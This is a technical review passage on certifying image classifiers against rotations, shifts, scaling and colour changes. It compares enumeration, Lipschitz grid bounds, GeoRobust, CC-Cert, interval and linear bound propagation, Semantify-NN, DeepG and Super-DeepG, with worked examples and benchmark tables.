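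Jiao and colleagues also tested a pretrained vision transformer, a design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It scored 81.4% on ImageNet but 36.1% on ObjectNet, a collection in which objects appear in varied poses and settings. Their method raised the ObjectNet score to 40.9%. The collections differ in several ways besides pose, so the drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet is at most indirect evidence about rotation. The study did not include vision-language models, which take both images and text, and its tests on transformed images did not isolate lighting.

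### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

Every worst-case accuracy in these studies depends on the attack used to measure it. With the same permitted transformations, the augmented CIFAR-10 network scored 85.9% under gradient search, 79.9% under worst-of-10 and 58.9% under grid search. Testing it with gradient search alone would have overestimated its worst-case accuracy by at least 27 percentage points.

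Grid search can also miss damaging transformations that fall between grid points. With 31 angles between −30° and 30°, neighbouring points are 2° apart. With five shifts along each axis, neighbouring shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. A network might pass at shifts of 0 and 12 pixels but fail at 6. Engstrom and colleagues observed separate ranges of damaging angles, which makes such missed failures a real possibility. Yang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with 7,500 transformations instead of 775 and found only slightly lower accuracy. This suggests that the coarser grid gives a good estimate for small images, but even the finer grid checks only finitely many points.

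Worst-of-10 training lowers the loss on the transformations it draws for the training images, and a penalty brings the outputs on sampled transformations closer together. Gandikota and colleagues point out that neither method can guarantee invariance. Training with proved bounds, by contrast, lowers an upper limit on the loss over the whole range of transformations.

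## Checking the parameter range by enumeration and search

Two direct methods can cover a whole parameter range using only the network's outputs. If a transformation can produce only finitely many different images, a program can test them all. Otherwise, it can test a grid of parameter values and use a bound on how fast the margin changes to cover the values in between.

### Testing every distinct image

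Whole-pixel shifts are the simplest case. Shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction produce 21 × 21 = 441 images, and a network that gives all of them the same label is robust over this range. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) built a tool called VeriVis on this idea in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* and extended it to eleven other transformations.

Rotation produces a finite number of distinct images only if the program rounds each pixel's new position to the nearest pixel. As the image turns anticlockwise, the pixel one step to the right of the centre keeps the same rounded position until 30°, when it has risen by half a pixel and its rounded position jumps up by one. A pixel 100 steps from the centre makes its first jump at 0.29°. VeriVis computes the angles of these jumps for every pixel. The image does not change between neighbouring jumps, so one test per interval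 is enough. The table gives the largest number of cases for a 224 × 224 image and the average time per image on VGG-19, an ImageNet network from 2014. The count of 400 for shifts is Pei and colleagues' own figure.

| Transformation | Range | Cases | Growth with the number of pixels n | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±100 of 255 levels | 200 | none | 5.0 |
| Translation | ±10 pixels | 400 | n | 8.6 |
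| Rotation | ±2° | 95,496 | n² | 714.5 |
| Scaling | factor 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | n² | 1,798.9 |
| Shear | ±0.01 | 250,000 | n³ | 1,863.5 |

Since VeriVis needs no access to the network's weights, Pei and colleagues also ran it on commercial image-recognition services. At $0.001 per query, the rotation test would cost about $95 per image, so they tested only transformations with few cases to check.

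MobileNet, a small ImageNet network with 70.7% accuracy, kept its label under all three reflections (horizontal, vertical and both) for only 32.8% of 100,000 test images.

Enumeration becomes slow when transformations are combined. With 400 shifts for each of 95,496 rotations, every image has 38 million transformed versions, which would take more than three days to check at the speed in the table. The proof for rotation also depends on rounding pixel positions. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change continuously with the angle, so there are no longer intervals of angles over which the image stays the same. Rounding the pixel values to 256 brightness levels would make the number of cases finite again, but much larger.

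### Covering the gaps between grid points

For a continuous rotation, a Lipschitz constant L for the margin covers the gaps between tested angles. If neighbouring grid angles are h degrees apart, no angle in the range is more than h/2 from a tested one, so the classifier withstands the whole range if

smallest margin on the grid > L · h/2.

For rotations of up to 30° either way, with L = 0.2 per degree and a step of 1°, the grid has 61 angles and the smallest margin must exceed 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the smallest margin is 0.06, the test is inconclusive. Halving the step lowers the requirement to 0.05 and raises the number of angles to 121.

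A sharper rule uses the margins at both ends of each gap. If these are a and b, the margin in between cannot fall below (a + b)/2 − L·h/2. If the angles on either side of the weak one have margins of 0.20, this bound is 0.13 − 0.1 = 0.03, which is positive, so no new tests are needed. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to bound pixel values instead of the network's output.

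With several parameters, the total number of grid points is the product of the numbers for each parameter, and the possible losses of margin add up. The next table shows the case where every parameter behaves like the angle in the example.

| Parameters | Points at the same step | Margin then required | Points needed to keep the requirement at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0.1 | 61 |
| 2 | 3,721 | 0.2 | 14,641 |
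| 3 | 226,981 | 0.3 | 5,929,741 |
| 4 | 13,845,841 | 0.4 | 3,373,402,561 |

Checking each parameter on its own would take only 4 × 61 = 244 points, but it would miss failures that occur only in combination. Bounja and Sakat give direct examples. For one CIFAR-10 image they combined two rotations with two shifts and measured the margin between the original label and one rival:

| | First shift | Second shift |
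|---|---|---|
| First rotation | −0.25 | 0.21 |
| Second rotation | 0.20 | −0.34 |

If rotation and shift acted independently, each margin would be the sum of a rotation term and a shift term, and the two diagonals would have the same total, but here the totals are −0.59 and 0.41. Bounja and Sakat predicted 27 such patterns from the untransformed images alone. When they ran the network, nine of the 27 appeared with clear margins.

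Bounja and Sakat also used their joint formula to choose the most damaging combination of rotation (up to 0.2°) and shift (up to a tenth of a pixel) for each of 512 CIFAR-10 images. These combinations changed the label of 51 images, compared with 41 for combinations chosen by adding up the separate effects. Brightness and contrast interact in this way only where a pixel reaches the black or white limit. The formula would be a certificate if its error had a proven limit, but they have none for the transformations they tested.

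### How GeoRobust searches the range

In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) took 251 seconds to run a ResNet-50 on a grid of 100,000 transformations of one ImageNet image. At that speed, the 3.4 billion points in the last row of the cost table would take 98 days. Their tool, GeoRobust, saves time by testing more densely where the margin is low. It adapts DIRECT, a 1993 search algorithm that does not require a known Lipschitz constant, and works as follows.

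1. It rescales every parameter's range to length 1, so that the ranges form a box with the untransformed image at its centre, and computes the margin there.
2. It divides the box. Along each of the longest sides it tests two points, a third of the side's length from the centre in either direction, and cuts the side into thirds. It cuts first along the side with the lowest new margin, which leaves the most promising points in the largest new boxes.
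3. It chooses the boxes to divide next. If K were the Lipschitz constant, a box with margin m at its centre and half-width σ could contain margins as low as m − Kσ. DIRECT selects the boxes for which this value is the lowest of all for some positive K. A small K favours boxes with low margins and a large K favours large, unexplored boxes. GeoRobust relaxes the rule to take two boxes of each size in most experiments, because a GPU can process many images at once.
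4. It estimates a lower bound. It computes the slope between each centre and the points tested around it, takes the largest slope found so far, and multiplies it by the distance from the point with the lowest margin to the corner of that point's box. It subtracts the product from the lowest margin and declares the image verified if the result is above zero.
5. It stops when it reaches a set number of rounds or queries, or when every selected box has reached the smallest permitted size. In the ImageNet benchmark the limits were 150 rounds, 3,000 queries and six cuts per side, which makes the smallest box 1/729 of the range wide.

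Suppose the range is again ±30° and the search divides one interval at a time. It tests 0°, −20° and 20° and finds margins of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. It then divides the interval around 20° and finds margins of 0.5 at 13.3° and 0.4 at 26.7°. The largest slope so far is (0.9 − 0.3)/20 = 0.03 per degree, and the interval around 20° now extends 3.3° to either side. After five tests, the estimated lower bound on the margin is 0.3 − 0.03 × 3.3 = 0.2.

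### Results on small and large networks

Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with published results for the same trained networks. TSS and GSmooth certify a smoothed version of the network, while DeepG bounds every pixel and passes the bounds through the network. The figures are the percentages of images each method verified, and the last column gives the accuracy remaining after a 2,000-point grid search.

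| Data and range | GeoRobust | TSS | GSmooth | DeepG | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 98.2 | 97.4 | 95.7 | at most 85.8 | 98.2 |
| MNIST, scaling ±30% | 99.2 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 85.0 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74.8 | 70.6 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 66.4 | 63.6 | not tested | 10.6 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 63.4 | 58.8 | 54.3 | 0.0 | 63.4 |

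GeoRobust matched the grid search in every row and took less than a second per image. On ImageNet, for a ResNet-50 under combined rotation, scaling and shifts in both directions, GeoRobust and a grid of 100,000 points both gave 46%. GeoRobust used about 1,300 queries and 4.5 seconds per image.

This speed made it possible to benchmark 18 ImageNet networks under combined rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. The table lists ten of the networks. "Attacked" is the accuracy under the worst combination the search found, and "verified" is the share with an estimated lower bound above zero. BEiT, ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

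| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Attacked | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4 | 54.0 | 31.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4 | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4 | 49.2 | 40.2 |
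| BEiT | 65 | 83.8 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6 | 65.6 | 58.2 |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2 | 34.6 | 13.2 |

Even the best network, the large BEiT, lost 20 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust and that extra depth helps more than extra width. The large ViT and BEiT beat their smaller versions, but the pattern is weak across different designs. The ResNet-50 withstood the attack better than the large ViT, which has more than ten times as many parameters.

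It is also unclear how much depth helps. Going from 50 to 101 layers raised the verified share by 17 points but accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points. The search made about 800 queries per image on the ResNet-50 and 1,290 on the ResNet-101, so part of the 17-point gain may come from the additional queries rather than the deeper network.

### Why an estimated constant does not give a proof

The largest slope between tested points can never exceed the true Lipschitz constant and is usually smaller. Using it as the estimate therefore usually makes the lower bound too high, which is the unsafe direction. In the five-test example, the image would count as verified under GeoRobust's rule, although the only angle tested between −30° and −10° was −20°. If the true constant were 0.2 per degree, the margin of 0.7 at −20° could fall to zero 3.5° away.

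A second gap in that example is that the bound covers only the box with the lowest margin found so far. Wang and colleagues state that the bound is valid provided this box contains the true minimum. A sound version would need a proved constant and the lowest bound over all the boxes. In their tests, the estimated bound changed whenever the search found a steeper slope, so an image declared verified could lose that status a few queries later.

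GeoRobust has a convergence theorem. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant K over the rescaled range of n parameters, then after T rounds the lowest margin found lies within K·(T + 1)^(−1/n) of the true minimum. After 150 rounds, this bound is 0.7% of K with one parameter and 29% with four. Since K is unknown, a user cannot tell how many rounds are enough. The limit on box size can also end the search early.

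The query counts follow the same pattern. With one parameter, the smallest boxes allow 729 test points, and GeoRobust used about 670 of them, nearly a full grid. With four parameters, it used about 1,300 out of 282 billion. *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation* (2026) reports a related weakness of DIRECT, which lost its speed advantage over a standard exact search above two dimensions when fitting geometric models to data.

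GeoRobust never verified more images than passed the grid search, so it appears to be an accurate and fast attack. Its "verified" figures are estimates, so they should not be grouped with deterministic certificates.

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, as *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes, but several algorithms compute proven upper bounds. The simplest, which *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) uses, multiplies the constants of the layers. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the product is 1,024. If the network's true constant is 5, a grid based on this bound has a step about 200 times finer than necessary in every parameter.

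### Bounding the chance of failure instead

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, ask a different question: if someone draws the transformation at random from the range, how likely is the label to change? Let d be half the gap between the network's two highest probabilities on the original image, and let Z be the largest change in any label's probability after a random transformation. If Z is below d, the label stays the same. For any positive t,

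P(Z ≥ d) ≤ (average of e^(tZ)) / e^(td).

CC-Cert estimates the average from 200 random transformations, tries 500 values of t and keeps the smallest bound. It repeats this 30 times and divides the largest result by 0.9 as a safety factor. The image counts as certified if the final number is below a chosen ε. The method works on the original network, without smoothing.

For rotations of up to 10°, a normally trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 73.4% of 500 test images at all 20 angles tested. CC-Cert certified 71.0% of the images for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 64.6% for ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

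The second figure rests on a strong assumption. Without further assumptions, 6,000 random tests with no failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.05%, which is millions of times larger than 10⁻¹⁰. Pautov and colleagues get a much smaller bound by assuming that the spread of e^(tZ) is about as large as its average. If the label changes on one hundred-thousandth of the range and the probabilities hardly move elsewhere, this assumption fails badly, but the 6,000 draws miss the bad region 94% of the time. CC-Cert could then report a bound far below 10⁻¹⁰ when the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵.

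Even a correct bound would not be a worst-case guarantee, because an attacker does not draw the angle at random. Under combined scaling and brightness changes, CC-Cert certified 10.4% of the CIFAR-10 images at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, but only 10.2% survived a test of selected parameter values, so at least one certified image failed at a known transformation. This does not contradict the bound, since a single point in a continuous range has probability zero. Pautov and colleagues leave the worst case to future work. Their bound suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as the vibration of a camera mount, as long as the assumed distribution matches the real one.

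## Bounding every pixel over a range of parameters

To prove that a network is correct for every angle in a range, a tool can enclose all the transformed images in a simple set and show that the network returns the correct label on the whole set. Such tools work in two stages. The pixel stage takes an image and a parameter range and computes limits for every pixel. The network stage carries those limits through the layers and checks that the correct label's lowest possible margin over each other label is above zero.

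Both stages can enlarge the set but cannot shrink it, so a successful proof is a deterministic certificate. The proof can still fail for a robust image, because the set usually contains images that no transformation in the range produces.

### Intervals and lines on three pixels

Take a row of three pixels with values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, and shift it to the right by t pixels, where t lies between 0 and 1. Bilinear interpolation gives

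middle pixel = 0.8 − 0.6t, right pixel = 0.2 + 0.6t.

The right pixel brightens as much as the middle one darkens, so their sum is always 1. Suppose the classifier is correct whenever this sum exceeds 0.9.

The simplest enclosure gives every pixel its own interval. In this example, both pixels range from 0.2 to 0.8, so the intervals allow any sum from 0.4 to 1.6 and the proof fails. A linear enclosure instead bounds each pixel from below and above with linear functions of t. The pixel values here are linear in t, so both bounds equal the pixel value. When the two pixels are added, the terms in t cancel and the sum is exactly 1.

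Parameter splitting, which cuts the range into n equal pieces and treats each separately, also makes the interval proof work. Within a piece each pixel changes by 0.6/n, so the intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 0.6/n on the sum. Six pieces give exactly 0.9, which is not enough, but seven give about 0.914, which is. The seven proofs together cover the whole range.

### Carrying the limits through the network

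Most image classifiers alternate between layers that compute weighted sums and a simple function called the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in turn. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a midpoint μ and a half-width r. A layer with weights W and offsets b then gives

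new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W|·r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the program applies the function to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, but the limits can be very loose on networks trained in the ordinary way.

The three pixels show where the looseness comes from. Let y be the middle pixel minus the right one, which equals 0.6 − 1.2t, and suppose the network computes

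margin = 1 − ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

Interval arithmetic correctly bounds y between −0.6 and 0.6. It then bounds each ReLU's output between 0 and 0.6, which gives a lower bound on the margin of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. But only one of the two ReLUs can be positive at a time, so the margin never falls below 0.4.

Linear relaxation retains this connection. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, a method that encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input y ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(y − l)/(u − l) and the lower line is αy, with α between 0 and 1. CROWN starts from the margin and works back towards the input, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines. To find a lower limit on the margin, it uses the lower line where the ReLU has a positive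 weight and the upper line where the weight is negative.

Both weights in the example are negative, so the lower bound on the margin uses the upper lines, which are 0.5y + 0.3 for the first ReLU and −0.5y + 0.3 for the second. The terms in y cancel, and the margin is at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is the exact minimum.

In a real network, the backward pass ends with a linear function of the pixels. Replacing each pixel with its linear bound gives a linear function of the transformation parameters, which is lowest at a corner of the range. DeepPoly, a 2019 verifier that several geometric tools use, propagates linear bounds in a similar way.

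Linear relaxation is usually not exact. If a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line gives 0.75 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0, and such errors build up from layer to layer. Splitting the parameter range into smaller pieces reduces these errors, because a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout a piece is linear there and needs no relaxation.

### Transformations as extra layers

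The geometric tools differ mainly in how they bound the pixels. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) introduced Semantify-NN, which adds layers in front of the classifier that turn the transformation parameter into the transformed image. A verifier designed for pixel noise can then treat the parameter as its input, so only one or two numbers vary instead of thousands of independent pixels.

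For brightness and contrast, the extra layer needs only two ReLUs per pixel. With z = (1 + a)·x + b, cutting the result to the range from 0 to 1 is the same as computing

ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

If z is 1.06, this gives 1.06 − 0.06 = 1. A saturation change uses the same pair of ReLUs to keep the new saturation between 0 and 1, then scales each colour's distance from the pixel's lightness.

Hue takes more terms. Mohapatra and colleagues measure it as a position h on the colour wheel from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60°. At full saturation and medium lightness, the red value is

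1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

This function stays at 1 until h = 1, falls to 0 at h = 2, stays there until h = 4 and is back at 1 from h = 5. At h = 1.5 it gives 0.5. Green and blue follow the same pattern at other positions on the wheel. The formulas reproduce the colour changes exactly, so all the looseness in the bounds comes from relaxing the ReLUs.

The table gives the average size of change that each method certified for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1. The last column is the average change at which a grid search found a wrong label.

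| Change | Same interval for every pixel | Separate interval per pixel | Semantify-NN | Semantify-NN with splitting | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.4° | 2.8° | 23.7° | 107.6° | 117.8° |
| Saturation | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

With splitting, the certified colour changes come within about 10% of those that fool the network, so there is little room to improve the certification. The figures come from 200 images, each tested against one randomly chosen rival label. A guarantee against all nine rival labels would cover the same range of changes or a smaller one.

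Rotation is much harder for this approach. At most angles, a given source pixel contributes nothing to a given pixel of the rotated image, but within a narrow range of angles its weight can rise to 1 and fall back to 0. Two straight lines can bound such a spike only loosely. Without splitting, Semantify-NN certified rotations of only 0.008° on average on the same network, and Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that ordinary splitting would need about 40,000 pieces.

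They reduced the computation with a technique called implicit splitting. The program computes the range of every ReLU's input separately for each small piece, then merges these ranges and builds a single set of lines that all the pieces share. This avoids repeating the part that takes the most computation for every piece. With 100 implicit pieces inside each ordinary piece of 0.5°, the average certified rotation rose to 10.65° on this network, while the grid search needed 30.81° to change the label. On an MNIST network the figures were 43.33° and 48.00°.

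Mohapatra and colleagues state a theorem that limits what shared lines can prove. If a verifier proves a set of images correct using one set of lines, it has also proved every blend of those images correct. Suppose the range contains a horizontal bar and the same bar turned by 90°. An equal blend of the two is a grey cross, which a classifier may rightly label differently from the bar. If it does, no proof with shared lines can succeed over the whole range, however robust the network is to rotation. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) notes that propagating bounds through image transformations, as Semantify-NN does, often gives loose or uninformative results.

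### Fast intervals on a graphics processor

An alternative is to accept loose intervals and compute so many of them that each piece of the range can be tiny. This is the idea behind the Fast Geometric Verifier of Yang and colleagues, the group that wrote *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. Earlier programs computed interpolation bounds pixel by pixel, because each pixel draws on different neighbours, and this order suits a GPU badly. The new algorithm does the same work for all pixels at once:

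1. For every pixel of the new image, it applies the inverse transformation to the whole piece of the range. The result is an interval for each coordinate of the source point.
2. It computes an interval for the bilinear weight of every source pixel in every new pixel. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels, so this interpolation grid has about a million entries.
3. More than 99% of the entries are typically zero. The program stores only the others, together with their row, their column and the number that belong to each new pixel.
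4. It multiplies the stored weights by the pixel values of the image and adds up the products for each new pixel.

Only the last step uses the image, so the program can build the grid once for a piece of the range and reuse it for thousands of images. Black padding needs no special treatment. For other padding rules, the program enlarges the image before these steps and crops the result.

Yang and colleagues work through a 3 × 3 image scaled by up to 2% in either direction. The source point of the top left pixel moves by at most about 0.02 along each axis. The top left pixel's own weight therefore lies between 0.96 and 1, the weights of its two neighbours between 0 and 0.02, and the weight of the centre pixel between 0 and 0.0004. If these four pixels have values of 0.55, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49, in that order, the interval for the new pixel's value is 0.53 to 0.57. The upper end is higher than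 all four source values, which is impossible for a weighted average. This happens because the interval is calculated as if all the weights could reach their maximum together.

For a batch of 256 MNIST images, the algorithm computed interval bounds for one rotation range in 0.0029 seconds, compared with 33.1 seconds for Semantify-NN's interval routine. On a CPU, handling one image at a time, it took 0.25 seconds. Better organisation of the calculation therefore accounts for a speedup factor of about 135, and the GPU and batching account for the rest.

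The network stage uses interval bound propagation, which is also fast. On MNIST networks trained for interval bounds, Yang and colleagues divided horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 2 pixels into pieces 0.05 pixels wide in each direction. The verifier processed all 80 × 80 = 6,400 pieces in 0.009 seconds per image. For a combination of shear, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness, it processed 16,384 pieces in 0.024 seconds.

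### DeepG

The interval in the scaling example was too wide because the program bounded the weights separately before adding them up. Balunović, Baader and colleagues argue in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that any method that bounds one operation at a time loses some precision at every step. Their 2019 tool, DeepG, treats the whole chain from parameter to pixel value as a single function and encloses it between two lines, or two planes if there are several parameters.

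Let p(κ) be the value of one pixel when the transformation has parameter κ. DeepG takes three steps to find a line w·κ + b that bounds p(κ) from below, and it finds the upper line in the same way.

**Fit a line to samples.** The program draws parameters κ₁, …, κₙ from the piece and computes the pixel's value at each. It then solves

minimise over w and b: average of [ p(κᵢ) − (w·κᵢ + b) ], subject to w·κᵢ + b ≤ p(κᵢ) for every i.

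This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle reliably. Its solution is as close to the samples as possible without rising above any of them, but it may rise above the pixel's value between samples.

**Bound the violation.** The program needs an upper limit on f(κ) = w·κ + b − p(κ), the amount by which the line rises above the true value. The negative of f is called the residual. If L is a Lipschitz constant for f and a part of the range has centre c and half-width h, then

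f(κ) ≤ f(c) + L·h

everywhere in that part. The program repeatedly divides the part with the highest limit until that limit is within a tolerance ε of the largest violation it has found.

The program then shifts the line down by subtracting the limit found in the second step from b. The line now stays below the pixel's value over the whole piece, so the enclosure is sound.

Balunović and colleagues illustrate the steps with one pixel of a handwritten digit, rotated by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 (45°). At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.9φ, which is at or below all five samples, but at φ = 0 it gives 1.07, above the maximum possible pixel value. The second step finds a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by their sum, 0.10, gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is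 a valid lower bound at every angle in this range.

DeepG computes a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of f. This is feasible because f consists of a short geometric formula and an interpolation. GeoRobust needed the Lipschitz constant of an entire network, which it estimated from test points. Durand and colleagues apply Lipschitz optimisation to homographies, the mappings between camera views of a flat surface.

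The next table compares DeepG with interval bounds on the pixels. Both methods split the parameter range into the same pieces and used the same networks, with DeepPoly for the network stage. The figures are percentages of the correctly classified images in a sample of 100.

| Data and range | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST, shifts ±2 pixels in both directions | 0.0 | 77.0 |
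| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° with shear ±2% | 0.0 | 54.2 |

These percentages are higher because they leave out misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 74 of the 100 images correctly, so 87.8% corresponds to 65 images.

Balunović and colleagues also tested a method that carries linear bounds through each operation separately. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, intervals certified no images, the step-by-step linear bounds 14% and DeepG 90%. For shears of up to 10%, the figures were 0%, 12% and 38%. Linear bounds therefore do better than intervals, but much of the gain comes from fitting them to the complete transformation.

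DeepG needs few samples. For small rotations combined with scaling, it certified 96.5% of the images using 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, and computing the lines took 1.2 seconds. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 raised the certified share only to 98.2% and increased the time to 46.1 seconds.

### Two lines on each side

The true values of a pixel often follow a curve with a peak or a bend, which one line on each side cannot match. Batten and colleagues therefore use several lines. Their lower limit is the highest of q lines and their upper limit is the lowest of q lines:

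max over j of (wⱼ·κ + bⱼ) ≤ p(κ) ≤ min over j of (w′ⱼ·κ + b′ⱼ).

When a white line one pixel wide on a black background shifts by t, between −0.5 and 0.5, the central pixel has the value 1 − |t|, which peaks at t = 0. A single upper line can do no better than the constant 1. With two upper lines, 1 + t and 1 − t, their minimum equals the pixel value exactly. The lower limit stays at 0.5 however many lines the method uses, because a maximum of lines can only bend upwards and the curve bends downwards. Adding the second upper line halves the area between the limits.

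Batten and colleagues use two lines on each side in their experiments. They first compute single lines as DeepG does and use them to choose a point at which to divide the samples. They then fit each new line as closely as possible to the samples in its part, while still bounding all the samples in the range. Finally, they use Lipschitz optimisation to shift the lines until the bounds are sound. The advantage over single lines is greatest for curves with one sharp bend and shrinks when the curve has many peaks.

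The test used 50 MNIST images without parameter splitting and allowed up to 30 minutes per image. On a convolutional network, using two lines instead of one raised the share of images certified from 20% to 48% for rotation by up to 10°, from 18% to 50% for shear and from 0% to 32% for a shift of 0.15 pixels. On a six-layer network without convolutions, the method certified at most 2% of the images, but the tighter limits helped the solver find actual failures, on 68% of the images instead of 16% for shear.

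The extra lines help less when the parameter range is split, because curves are straighter over short pieces. On CIFAR-10 under small rotations and shears, DeepG certified 54.2% of the correctly classified images. With the solver that Batten and colleagues used, single lines certified 65.0% and two lines 66.0%, so nearly all of the gain over DeepG came from the solver.

That solver, Venus, uses mixed-integer linear programming. It represents each ReLU's two states by a variable that is either 0 or 1, and in the worst case it has to search every combination. This method gives more precise results than linear relaxation but is hard to scale to large networks. Verifying each CIFAR-10 image took about 205 seconds.

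### Super-DeepG

In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA instead kept DeepG's single lines and reorganised the calculation to use many more pieces. Their tool, Super-DeepG, replaces the linear program and the repeated division of the range with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The best lower line always touches at least one sample, because if it touched none, raising it slightly would reduce the average gap. The new first step therefore tries each sample in turn as the point of contact. The line's slope must be no greater than the slope from that point to every sample on its right, and no less than the slope to every sample on its left. These conditions leave an interval of permitted slopes, which may be empty.

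The average gap is smallest at one end of the interval. The largest permitted slope is best if the contact point lies to the left of the average sample, and the smallest is best otherwise. The paper's printed formula swaps these two cases, which would make the gap larger. The program compares the results for all contact points and keeps the line with the smallest average gap.

In DeepG's example, let the contact point be the sample at 0.1. The slopes from it to the other four samples are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. The line must stay below all of them, so its slope can be at most −0.9. A slope of −0.9 gives the line 1.07 − 0.9φ, which is also the linear program's solution.

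For the second step, Super-DeepG reuses the GPU code of Batten and colleagues to compute Lipschitz constants. For the third, it divides the piece into N equal parts and evaluates the residual r, the pixel's value minus the line, at the midpoints m₁, …, m_N. The correction to the line is

δ = (smallest r(mᵢ)) − L·(width of the piece)/(2N).

These midpoints are independent, so the GPU can process them together, whereas DeepG must divide the range one step at a time. To match DeepG's tolerance ε, the number of midpoints N must be at least L·(width)/(2ε). For a 1° piece with L = 29 per radian and ε = 0.001, that is about 250 midpoints. The network stage uses either CROWN or a combination of CROWN and intervals that needs less computation.

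### How the verifiers compare

Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG, the Fast Geometric Verifier and Super-DeepG on the same networks and the first 100 test images of each dataset. None of these networks had been trained for interval bounds. The TinyImageNet network comes from a 2024 verification competition, and the others come from the DeepG paper. Certified accuracy is a percentage of all 100 images.

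| Data, range and clean accuracy | Method | Size of each piece | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30°, 98% | DeepG | 1° | 98 | 210.72 |
| | Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.40 |
| | Fast Geometric Verifier | 0.0025° | 70 | 2.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10°, 74% | DeepG | 1° | 65 | 2,389.70 |
| | Super-DeepG | 1° | 65 | 1.90 |
| | Fast Geometric Verifier | 0.00002° | 23 | 44.40 |
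| TinyImageNet, ±5°, 59% | Super-DeepG | 0.02° | 18 | 3.73 |
| | Fast Geometric Verifier | 0.0002° | 10 | about 10 |

On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified every image that the network classified correctly. It was about 500 times faster than DeepG, but it ran on a GPU. DeepG does not support a GPU for this work, so it ran on a CPU that Cohen and colleagues describe as slower than the one in the original study. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG also used fewer samples per line than DeepG, and it took 7.58 seconds with DeepG's settings.

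In earlier measurements by Yang and colleagues, DeepG took 78 seconds per image on their machine to certify the same 65% on CIFAR-10. That is about 41 times as long as Super-DeepG's 1.90 seconds, which gives another estimate of the speed-up. The advantage is large but depends heavily on DeepG's settings and hardware.

The piece size matters more than the precision of each line. On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86 images with 6° pieces, fewer than the 91 published for the method of Batten and colleagues, which Cohen and colleagues could not run themselves. With 1° pieces and otherwise the same settings, Super-DeepG certified 98 images, but the time per image rose from 1.14 to 8.54 seconds. Cutting the samples per line from 1,000 to 10 and the midpoints from 14,500 to 250 reduced the time to 0.40 seconds, and Super-DeepG still certified 98 images.

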